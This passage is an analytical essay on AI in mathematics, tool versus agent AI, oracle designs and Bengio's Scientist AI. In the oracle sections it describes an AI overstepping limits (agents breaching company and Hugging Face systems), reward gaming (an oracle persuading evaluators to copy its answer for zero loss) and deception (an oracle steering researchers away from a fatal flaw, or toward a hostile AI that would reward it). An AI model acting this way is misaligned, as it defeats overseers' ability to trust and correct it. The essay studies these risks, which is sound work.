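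The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example. The hypothesis places all the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, and the new proof excludes them from part of the surrounding strip for the first time. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the proof would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. Leech and colleagues nevertheless rate its practical value as none. It removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast.

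According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude posted a Lean proof of the full hypothesis in early December. If the proof is correct, it answers Alice's question, though Bob could still ask what the answer is for.

Another result lowers the bound on the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers, a calculation that computers perform constantly. For tables with *n* rows, the best known bound grew as about *n*^2.37, and the new one grows as *n*^2.25. Such bounds leave out a constant factor. If that factor were 1,000 times larger for the new method, the new method would be faster only once *n*^0.12 exceeded 1,000, at about 10²⁵ rows. thezvi cites a commentator who had not yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

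These examples support Bob's doubts about practical use, but a result with no practical use can still matter within mathematics. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the assumption that something like the new result about zeros was true, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. The theorem oracle's single bit would have been enough to remove the assumption, but a mathematician who wanted to reuse the method would need to read the 199-page paper.

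### What First Proof tests

The 4,000 problems were public before OpenAI used them, so a model might have found part of an answer in existing papers. First Proof, a project by mathematicians, avoids this by using questions they have solved but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Each question had a human proof of roughly five pages or less.

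The first round had no formal grading. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available systems confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, and that two of the proofs survived expert review. OpenAI thought at least six of its attempts were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

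For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. At least two referees graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. Referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

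The third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages instead of eight. First Proof (2026) announced in October that some system had solved every problem. The table compares ProofCouncil, a program that calls several AI models and checks their work, with OpenAI's best public model at the time.

| System | Solved in June | Cost for ten problems | Solved in October | Cost for ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
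| ProofCouncil | 7 | $3,200 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model | 5 | $117 | 7 | $36 |

The rounds used different problems, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but answers have become cheap. In October, OpenAI's model cost an average of $3.60 per problem. Thirty experts met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions from five systems. If they all worked full days, grading took an average of at least 1.2 days of an expert's time per solution.

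The project tests only part of what mathematicians do. The first paper says that the most important work is often working out what the question is and developing the concepts needed to answer it. It gives the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it, but only after William Thurston had found a new way to think about such spaces and Richard Hamilton had invented equations describing how they change.

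Every question in First Proof came with this work already done. First Proof estimates that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few such questions a year. Many of the ten questions came from larger projects, where identifying them as the crucial steps had taken considerable effort.

### Conjectures made by machines

A computer can easily produce mathematical statements that nobody has made before. Suppose a program can compute 50 numerical properties of networks, such as the number of connections or the length of the longest path. It can form 50 × 49 = 2,450 conjectures of the form "this property is never larger than that one" and test each on a million networks. A conjecture that holds for all of them may be true, but it may also be obvious, already known or uninteresting.

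*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a more successful combination of human and machine work. An AI used by Davies and colleagues helped with problem finding by detecting a correlation in mathematical data. Mathematicians decided that the correlation was worth explaining, turned it into a precise theorem, and proved it.

There is still no accepted test of how well a machine can do this alone. In the report on the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues call discovering interesting conjectures at least as important as proving them, but they have no concrete proposal for measuring it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* listed it among the abilities its author could not assess. It therefore remains possible that current models are good at it.

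Experts could rate human and machine conjectures without being told which are which, as First Proof does with proofs. But experts disagree about what is interesting. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom, who helped choose a list of problems, expects every mathematician to wonder why some of them were included.

A program could instead count how many open problems a conjecture would settle if it were true. This count is objective, but it measures only the conjecture's use for questions people have already asked, so a conjecture that opened a new subject would score zero.

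### Whether problems or judges run out

Mathematicians are not close to running out of problems. OpenAI's model has no reported result on more than nine-tenths of the 4,000, and new problems keep appearing. If 10,000 mathematicians each produced three questions a year of the kind used in First Proof, they would add 30,000 a year, more than seven times the original 4,000.

Most of those would be small questions, though, and important ones are much scarcer. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have settled, in a single day's release, 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The remaining problems are probably harder, but many problems on the list took decades to become important, and nobody can replace them at that speed.

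Companies could also reduce the supply through the way they use these problems. After OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter. According to Hindustan Times, they warned that using open problems to test AI models could close lines of inquiry before they produce new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

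The mathematician Terence Tao also expects behaviour to change. In a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted, he says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. If they do, people will still find good questions, but fewer of those questions will reach anyone who could answer them.

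The more immediate shortage is of experts to judge the results. If one expert needed ten working days for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 30 years. A hundred experts could do it in less than four months, but only if the right specialists were free, and few people may be qualified to judge any particular paper. Lean can do much of the checking for correctness, but even this can be laborious. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean code because the library lacked a result that the proof used.

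A proof that passes the checker may still teach people very little. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports complaints that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. It compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and finds that they are more likely to differ where the proofs are more complex. In First Proof's third round, a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

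For now, mathematicians can't answer all the questions they have, or absorb all the answers. If AI systems learn to write clearer proofs, answers will become easier to absorb, and a shortage of important questions may then limit progress more. Understanding why an answer is true also often leads mathematicians to their next question. Leech and his coauthors note that the result about the Riemann hypothesis has already led to further work.

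## Tool AI against agents: what it costs to wait for a human question

OpenAI's mathematics model worked on problems that people chose, and the oracles in the earlier proposals also wait for a question. An agent acts without waiting for a person at each step. Since 2012, writers on AI risk have argued over whether a very capable system can leave all action to people, and whether its owners would accept the delay.

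### A map service as the model

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses Google Maps as his example of a tool AI in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), part of a critique of Yudkowsky's institute. The program scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

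Karnofsky calls an AI a tool if it works out which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then shows a person the result. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so he expects they could also build a very general AI without the instruction to act.

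He distinguishes a tool from an oracle because the discussions he had read treated an oracle as a confined AI with its own goals. He argues that a tool has no goals of its own and therefore no reason to trick anyone. A tool still counts as an oracle in the broader sense, but people only have to give it a goal, not a list of candidate answers.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky grants that a system that only shows plans might be the best option, but argues that both of its steps are harder than they sound. Calculating a plan takes more than scoring a list. For the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed about 30 years to establish that some positions require 20 moves and to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A planner that improved on human work of this kind would have to do original research and write new programs.

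Displaying the reasons for a recommendation is also difficult. If a chess program recommends a move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can work out unaided whether the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could still make the protein and test it without understanding the reasoning, so the objection is stronger for plans that nobody can test first, such as the new world economy.

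Designers could require the system to give reports that people understand, but it would then have to choose among explanations by predicting how people will react. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a forum commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

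This example assumes that the system chooses what to report based on the effect on the patient, which Karnofsky's design doesn't instruct it to do. The disagreement is therefore about whether programmers can write a reporting step that doesn't choose on that basis. They clearly can for a map, but a plan with a million steps requires some way to choose which ten the reader sees, and neither side describes a safe one.

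A tool may also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes the best use of the available resources, and the AI is one of them. Suppose a factory manager asks how to cut delays, and the tool answers that it should run the schedule itself. If the manager agrees, the tool becomes an agent without having deceived anyone.

### The argument from competition

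Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI because most software already works that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software never consults anyone, and that people notice the few programs that do. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a computer reallocates its memory without asking, because human advice would not be worth the effort of getting it.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, develops this into an economic argument. The slow human step limits the speed of the whole process, so the gain from removing it grows as the software improves. Suppose a trading decision takes one second of a program's time, followed by one second of a person's. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the program takes only a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes the system 101 times as fast.

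People can also start to make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players use computers during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked from moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Customers add to the pressure for agents, since a traveller cares more about arriving than about getting good directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the laboratories' work on agents to business sense and user demand. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

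Karnofsky responded to a version of this argument in which laboratories build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He argued that a programmer willing to take that risk would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point about what safety researchers should work on, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure to build agents.

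The pressure to skip human checking varies greatly between uses. If engineers ask for the design of a flood barrier that will take ten years to build, a month of checking adds less than 1 per cent to the total time, so a rival would gain little by skipping it. But a trading firm that waited a month for approval could not stay in business.

### A learner that picks its own queries

Gwern's other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from.

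Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of 1,024 heat settings at which a new plastic melts. She knows that it melts at the highest setting, and that if it melts at one setting, it melts at every hotter one. A learner that picks its own tests starts at setting 512. If the plastic melts, the answer is among the lower 512 settings, and if not, it is among the upper 512. Each further test halves the remaining range, so ten tests always find the right setting, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

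Another learner receives test results in random order, with no repeats. It can be certain only when it has seen the plastic melt at the right setting and stay solid at the one below, which takes about 680 tests on average. It could settle for a rough answer sooner, but each halving of its remaining uncertainty would take about twice as many tests, while the first learner needs just one more. Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Settles for the general pattern in a simple problem, where the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them and to 1/ε if it does not.

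The ten tests have to happen one after another, because each depends on the result of the one before. This matters if a person has to approve every request.

| Plan | Tests | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 10 | 10 |
| 31 evenly spaced tests, then 31 within the remaining gap | 62 | 2 |
| Test all the unknown settings at once | 1,023 | 1 |

If an approval takes a day and the tests are quick, the plan with 62 tests finishes in two days and the plan with ten takes ten. The faster plan is better if tests are cheap, but if each one costs £10,000, the slower plan saves £520,000. So requiring approval may slow the learner down or make it use more data, depending on which the engineer can more easily accept.

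She could avoid the choice by approving the halving rule once, with a limit on the temperature. Karnofsky allowed for this when critics objected that collecting data is itself an action. His tool would normally explain what further data it needed and why, but people could let it make a fixed set of safe requests and stop checking each one after seeing that they worked as intended. The tool would then carry out some of its own steps, so it would already be partly an agent.

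The engineer could also have thought of halving the range herself. Gwern's argument is stronger when the most informative test depends on thousands of things the learner already knows, and no person could work out which test to run.

Many of the choices described in Gwern's essay happen inside the computer. A neural network can concentrate on the relevant part of an image or spend longer on a difficult case. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. An oracle can have all these abilities and still do nothing in the world except answer questions. Gwern's argument is therefore much weaker against a system that practises in simulation and then waits for questions than against one that learns only from data people give it. Such practice may still give the system goals its designers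 did not intend, which was also a worry about trained oracles.

Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools, since an agent can always choose only to communicate. He acknowledges that this requires the agent to have learned when acting does not help. Agents are also harder to program and need much more computing power to train.

### Where people slowed AI work down in 2026

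Software companies now have enough experience with AI agents to test part of the economic argument. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

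The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the company's total grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

Review was the slow step. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that received no human review rose from roughly 11 to about 99.

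The remaining reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved twice as many without comment. The company had to either wait or check less, and it checked less, much as Gwern expected of people who supervise fast machines.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. Their measures could still have missed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company set no limit on AI spending, and developers chose when to start using the tools, so the gains are probably larger than most companies would see.

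Formulation does not seem to have limited the company, since its developers found enough work to triple the number of changes. But the number of changes does not measure their value. The added work included many new features and bug fixes, and nobody checked whether customers needed them.

OpenAI's researchers are a closer parallel to a team with a powerful oracle. *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in September, gives data about their work. By mid-August they were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people decide what needs doing and agents take on limited parts of it.

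Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents still needed frequent human input on difficult tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one intervention. OpenAI counted the interventions but did not time them, so the figures do not establish that intervention was the slowest step.

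The length of each intervention could greatly affect how many agents one person can supervise. A researcher might run four agents on six-hour tasks, two of which need help once. If each intervention takes 15 minutes, she spends half an hour helping and could supervise many more agents. If each takes two hours, she spends four of her six hours helping. The published count of interventions is compatible with either case. It also leaves out the time people spent choosing the tasks and assessing the results, either of which might have taken longer than all the interventions together.

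### Late answers and missing answers

Agents can cause delays as well as save time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Confining a system to answering questions is meant to prevent this kind of unsanctioned action. OpenAI then slowed its research to improve security, and according to Help Net Security it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

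A fair comparison has to weigh such losses against the hours people spend asking and checking, and account for what they do with the time and equipment they save by restricting a system. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, the computing power it gave them fell by about 59 per cent in a week, but other models received about 17 per cent more, which made up for most of the fall. The restriction therefore reduced the company's research, and slowed AI development as a whole, by less than the first figure suggests.

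Waiting for a human question often just means that the owners get the same answer later. That delay is minor if they want a few valuable answers and already know what to ask. The engineers with the flood barrier lose a month. If the oracle's design prevents one serious flood, it hardly matters that an agent could have produced 500 other designs in the same period.

Sometimes, however, a delay means that people never get a useful answer. Some answers go out of date, and Gwern gives the example of a military drone that reports where a wanted man was an hour ago. Other tasks need so many rounds of trial and error that a delay at each one makes them impossible in practice. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so it has to try its best movement, learn from the result and try again. If it needed 10,000 attempts and a person approved one a day, the process would take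 more than 27 years.

A tool AI also has less reach when nobody thinks of the question, and approving requests faster cannot help with that. An agent with a broad assignment, such as reducing a factory's waste, might find a leaking pump that nobody had thought to ask about. A tool given the same goal and the right data might find it too, so part of this loss comes from asking narrow questions.

The 2026 figures provide little evidence on whether agents extend reach in this way. High-level planning remained rare among OpenAI's agents, and the study of the software company did not record who first thought of each change.

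## Letting the oracle help choose the questions

An oracle restricted to a narrow set of questions is more useful if it can help people decide what to ask. Several entries in the 2019 contest give the oracle part of this work. Scientist AI, a design that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published in 2025, would also propose its own experiments.

### Picking which doubt to think about

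"Plan Criticism", William_S's winning entry, delegates the least to the oracle. People list lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks one for them to examine. They score the pick by comparing it with a randomly chosen alternative, the method Armstrong proposed for research projects.

A team that spends a month on each of 32 lines of thought would need 32 months to investigate them all. An honest oracle puts the best line first, so the team reaches it within two months, including the month spent on the random rival.

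In *Contest*, William_S says that judges should rate a line of thought as very useful if it exposes a fatal flaw, but the oracle's reward depends only on which of the two lines wins. On a list of 32, the best line earns an average of 1 and the second best earns 30/31. An oracle with hidden aims could therefore steer the team away from a fatal flaw and lose only about 3 per cent of its reward. The team would find a real but smaller problem and have no reason to be suspicious. If the reward grew with the seriousness of the flaw, as in "Bug Finder", the oracle would lose more by doing this.

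cousin_it described a case in which an oracle that cares only about its reward would also mislead people. Suppose a hostile AI is about to arise, and one of the listed actions would stop it. If that AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward after taking over, the oracle does better to recommend something else. The same could happen with a list of doubts, if thinking about one of them would lead people to stop the AI. A short list gives little protection here, because the harm comes from the entry that the oracle passes over.

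After the contest closed, the user John_Maxwell suggested a version in which nobody has to list the doubts. The oracle would highlight lines in the plan, along with up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of papers and forum posts, that together best pinpoint the flaw. He reasoned that an unforeseen problem will probably resemble one somebody has met before, but nobody can keep all those earlier problems in mind. The oracle could lead people to a doubt that none of them had. But choosing three paragraphs from a million conveys about 57 bits, compared with five for choosing one line of thought from 32.

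### Breaking a question into smaller ones

Hubinger's entry uses the counterfactual oracle. A person asks a question, *Q*, and the oracle answers it. If an erasure hides the answer, a person has to answer *Q* as well, but may put other questions to the oracle along the way. An automatic system then compares the two answers. If *M* is the oracle, *H*(*Q* | *M*) is the person's answer with the oracle's help, and *d* measures how far apart two texts are, the oracle's loss is

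$$L_M = d\big(H(Q \mid M),\ M(Q)\big)$$

Suppose a person wants to know how a city could halve its road accidents. They might ask the oracle which junctions are most dangerous and what each possible measure would cost, then combine the replies. The oracle learns to predict this combined answer. It also learns to predict what people would say about the cost of each measure if they could ask for help, so each reply already draws on further replies.

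If each person works for an hour and asks five sub-questions, and the questions go four levels down, the final answer represents 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 hours of human work, but people do very little of it. If each question has a 1 per cent chance of erasure, people spend about 1.05 hours on average on an erased question, including any of its sub-questions that are also erased.

A person still has to notice the accidents and ask the main question. People write sub-questions only after an erasure. Otherwise, the oracle's answer reflects its prediction of what they would have asked and how they would have used the replies. This spares people much of the work of writing questions. The automatic score measures whether the oracle's answer resembles the person's, so it does not depend on whether accidents become less frequent.

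A reader of *Contest* found a way for the oracle to get a perfect score without answering anything. The oracle could respond to every question with a convincing argument that the person reading it should submit that same argument as the answer. If the person is convinced, the two texts match exactly and the loss is zero. This would not work for a question about future forum posts, as long as the people writing the posts never consult the oracle.

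### The dispute about nested questions

Wei Dai asked whether people could safely consult the oracle after an erasure. In Hubinger's design, the oracle has to predict a person's answer, and that person reads the oracle's replies to the sub-questions. The oracle might shape those replies to make the person's main answer easier to predict. For instance, if it recommended speed cameras in every reply, the person would very probably recommend them too.

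Christiano thought nesting the questions made little difference. He argued that an oracle that maximises its payoff on each question separately gains nothing by making another question easier. If it cares about its performance more broadly, asking questions one after another is also dangerous, because it could answer the first in a way that leads to an easier second one.

Wei Dai thought nesting questions did make a difference for an oracle that wants to do well on a fixed set of possible questions. Manipulation can make a particular question easier if questions are nested, but if they come one after another, it can only change which ones people ask. This argument assumed that each question came with a full history of earlier questions and answers, and he later conceded that an escaped oracle could supply a false history.

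Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only if all the sub-questions were erased too, so that nobody read any of its replies. With five sub-questions and a 1 per cent chance of erasure for each question, the original question and all its sub-questions would be erased together once in a trillion attempts. Wei Dai pointed out a more basic problem. People would have to answer every sub-question by hand, and in a large tree of questions they would run out of resources, so the oracle's prediction would be useless. It would make more sense for the oracle to predict what people would write after thinking normally for a while, as in his entry about forum posts.

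Hubinger then tried to remove any gain from cooperation between copies of the oracle. His new loss subtracts from each copy's error the average error of the others in the same tree:

$$L_i = d_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d_j$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the error on question *i*, and *n* is the number of erased questions. With errors of 2, 4 and 6, the three losses are −3, 0 and 3. If the copies halved all their errors by manipulating people, the losses would be −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The total is zero both times, so the copies gain nothing as a group.

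Hubinger saw that this would not change ordinary training. A copy's own answer does not affect the subtracted average, so gradient descent adjusts the oracle exactly as it did before. The fix works only if designers can already build a system that pursues exactly the loss they specify.

Christiano objected to arguing from incentives because training may produce an oracle with other aims, and his objection applies here too. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong wrote that Christiano's critique had helped him understand both their approaches.

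Christiano is right that nesting is harmless if the oracle optimizes only its answer to the current question, but nobody in the discussion knew how to guarantee that. If training produced an oracle that gave even slight weight to its other answers, nested questions would let it influence the person whose answer it has to predict. Sub-questions with answers that people can check, such as the number of accidents at each junction, would give it less opportunity to do so.

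### A committee that rarely meets

In "Superintelligent Agents", Wei Dai delegates more to the oracle. People ask the counterfactual oracle what a committee would recommend doing next, and then follow the recommendation. That may be to ask the oracle another question. After an erasure, the real committee has to decide what to do next, and its decision shows how accurate the oracle's prediction was.

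The predicted committee could, for example, recommend asking what would happen after each of 20 possible actions. People would then ask the oracle which action the committee would recommend if it knew the predicted results. After an erasure on a question about consequences, they carry out the action and then describe or rate what happened. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure per question, they would have to try one of the 20 actions in about one comparison out of five. They can therefore ask only about actions they would be willing to take.

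The real members choose the assignment, but they do not have to think of the later questions. Over 1,000 decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of erasure, the committee would meet about ten times. If each meeting took an hour, this would save about 990 hours compared with meeting for every decision. Wei Dai proposed connecting the output directly to equipment that carries out the decisions, so that the system could act faster. The resulting system is an agent, even though its only intelligent part answers questions.

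People may lose a safeguard by delegating this much, as another of his entries shows. In "Hacking/phishing assistant", people write possible messages to a target, and the oracle predicts the response to each. Wei Dai considered this safer than training an AI to write the messages, because people would avoid ones that could cause psychological damage or create self-replicating code. He suggested adding an imitation of a person to speed up the system, but the safeguard would then depend on how faithfully the imitation reproduced human caution.

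### Why a suggestion is not harmless

Suggesting a question is much like advising people what to do, because people who accept the suggestion give it time and money that they could have spent on another question. Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle what to study next, and the oracle suggests a rare side effect of a common painkiller. The ministry moves five scientists to this topic from a study of contaminated drinking water. Even if the oracle has said nothing false and the new study finds something, people could die because the water study lost those scientists.

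The ministry can check the answer to the painkiller question, but it is harder to check whether another question would have been more useful. "Plan Criticism" deals with this by making people also work on a randomly chosen rival. The ministry could do the same, but it would need a second study.

An oracle may also favour questions that are easy for it. Suppose it gives the probability of a yes and loses points equal to the squared error. On a question whose answer is yes with probability *p*, it loses *p*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.0099 for an event with a 1 per cent chance, and nothing for a certainty. An oracle that could choose its own questions would therefore score best by asking ones whose answers it already knew.

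Bengio, Cohen and colleagues mention a more serious version of this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). An AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. They therefore want a system that has no preferences about what happens and proposes experiments based on how much people would learn from them.

### How Scientist AI would propose experiments

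Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories about what caused a set of observations, with a probability for each. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Suppose there are two theories about a drug. The first has a probability of 70 per cent and implies that the drug has a 90 per cent chance of working, while the second has a probability of 30 per cent and implies a 20 per cent chance. The machine should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent.

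Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI must have intelligence, ways to act in the world and goals to pose the dangers they fear, and they try to remove the goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program has a goal if it prefers winning to losing, but not if it only estimates who will win. They also want each question to have a single correct probability, so that the system can't choose between answers to influence people, and they give it no memory between questions.

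To propose experiments, they would train a separate generator on simulated research. The system samples a possible experiment, then a theory that might be true, then a result the experiment would produce if that theory were true. It then calculates how much the result would reveal about which theory is right. A network trained on many such examples learns to estimate how informative an experiment will be, and the generator learns to propose informative experiments more often. People carry out the proposed experiments and add the results to the data.

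People still choose the field and supply the data, but they no longer have to design each experiment. The Scientist AI would also check whether the proposed experiments are dangerous or unethical. Bengio and colleagues mention the risk of an AI tampering with its sources of information, for example by altering an instrument to make it appear more informative. They suggest ruling out such tampering and having the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

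Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build an AI of this kind. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and in November 2026 described the system as still being built. LawZero's *Research* web page describes a generator that supplies creative ideas and is "held accountable by a neutral estimator", meaning one with no preference about which ideas are true.

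Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety case for the predictor puts any work that requires agency into separate code, called the scaffold, that people can inspect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gives searching and using tools as examples of such work. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail compares the chance of harm if people get the answer with the chance if they don't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For instance, an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the log-odds by about 2.3.

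Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To define *R*, they group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, since the theorem does not provide real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect both to be small because serious harm requires coordinated errors, which are rare by chance and which training does not reward.

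The theorem covers only the predictor, and the safety of agentic scaffolds is left to other work. Code that decides which questions to raise would probably belong to the scaffold, so the theorem would not cover the part that would save people the most work. The guardrail does not fill this gap, because it compares making a suggestion with making none. It would pass a harmless question about a painkiller even if that question drew scientists away from work on contaminated water.

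Bengio has since qualified the description of the system as non-agentic. When the podcast host Wiblin asked whether the design was more consistent with agency than people had realized, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained it better.

### What information gain leaves out

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes with probability *p*, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

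$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards. An experiment that settles the question leaves no uncertainty, so its expected gain is the full initial entropy, *H*(*p*).

Suppose historians think it equally likely that the builder of a village church was left-handed or right-handed. Settling the question yields 1 bit of information. Suppose also that a dam has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in the next flood. Finding out whether it will collapse yields only about 0.08 bits on average. An answer that it will collapse would carry 6.6 bits, but there is only a 1 per cent chance of getting that answer, and an answer that it will hold carries almost no information because people already expected it. By this measure, the church question is worth about 12 times as much as the dam question.

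Suppose the generator proposed questions with probability proportional to their information gain. If it could choose from the question about the dam and 1,000 trivial questions like this one, it would propose the one about the dam about once in 12,400 attempts.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Scientist AI, which would measure information only about theories that explain a given set of observations, so engineers who gave it data on dams would not get proposals about churches. But it might still rank deciding between two equally likely theories about the colour of the concrete above investigating a 1 per cent chance of collapse.

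The value of information takes account of what people will do with an answer. If *a* is an action, *y* is the answer and *U* is a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is, the value is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, y)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a)$$

The first term is how well people can expect to do if they learn the answer before they choose, and the second is how well they can expect to do without it. Suppose a collapse would cost £10 billion and reinforcing the dam for £200 million would prevent it. Without a study, leaving the dam alone has an expected cost of £100 million, which is cheaper than reinforcing it. With a perfect study, people would reinforce the dam only if it would otherwise collapse, at an average cost of £2 million. The study is therefore worth up to £98 million.

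| Question | Information gain | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the church builder left-handed? | 1 bit | £0 |
| Will the dam collapse, if reinforcing it costs £200 million? | 0.08 bits | £98 million |
| Will the dam collapse, if reinforcing it costs £50 million? | 0.08 bits | £49.5 million |
| Will the dam collapse, if nobody can do anything about it? | 0.08 bits | £0 |

If reinforcing the dam costs only £50 million, people should do it even without a study, so the study can save them at most the cost of unnecessary work. In the last case, they would learn just as much about the dam, but the answer would not change what they do. The church question has no value here because no decision depends on it. If the villagers would enjoy knowing the answer, the utility function should include that enjoyment.

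### Borrowing a utility function

The £98 million depends on a judgement about how bad a collapse would be, and Scientist AI is designed not to prefer one outcome to another. A defender of the design could reply that it only has to predict what people prefer, which it can do without preferring any outcome itself. It could estimate how residents would weigh a flood against higher taxes, and the scaffold could use those estimates to rank the questions.

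The 2026 design already allows value judgments at one point. When several predictions would each be self-fulfilling, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. People could audit the weights for ranking questions in the same way.

The system's estimates would not have to be very accurate to help. If it put the cost of a collapse at £1 billion instead of £10 billion, the study would still be worth £8 million, far more than the church question. So this reply works well for dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid.

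Critics can answer that the goals have only moved from the predictor to the scaffold. Yudkowsky's old objection was that a system that advises people on what to ask has to understand what they value, and this system would have to understand that too. The combined system would also favour some outcomes over others, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by having a goal. They accept that a language model without goals can serve the goals that surrounding code gives it, and they warn that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. Ranking questions by value of information is close to planning, because the system has to work out what people would do after each answer.

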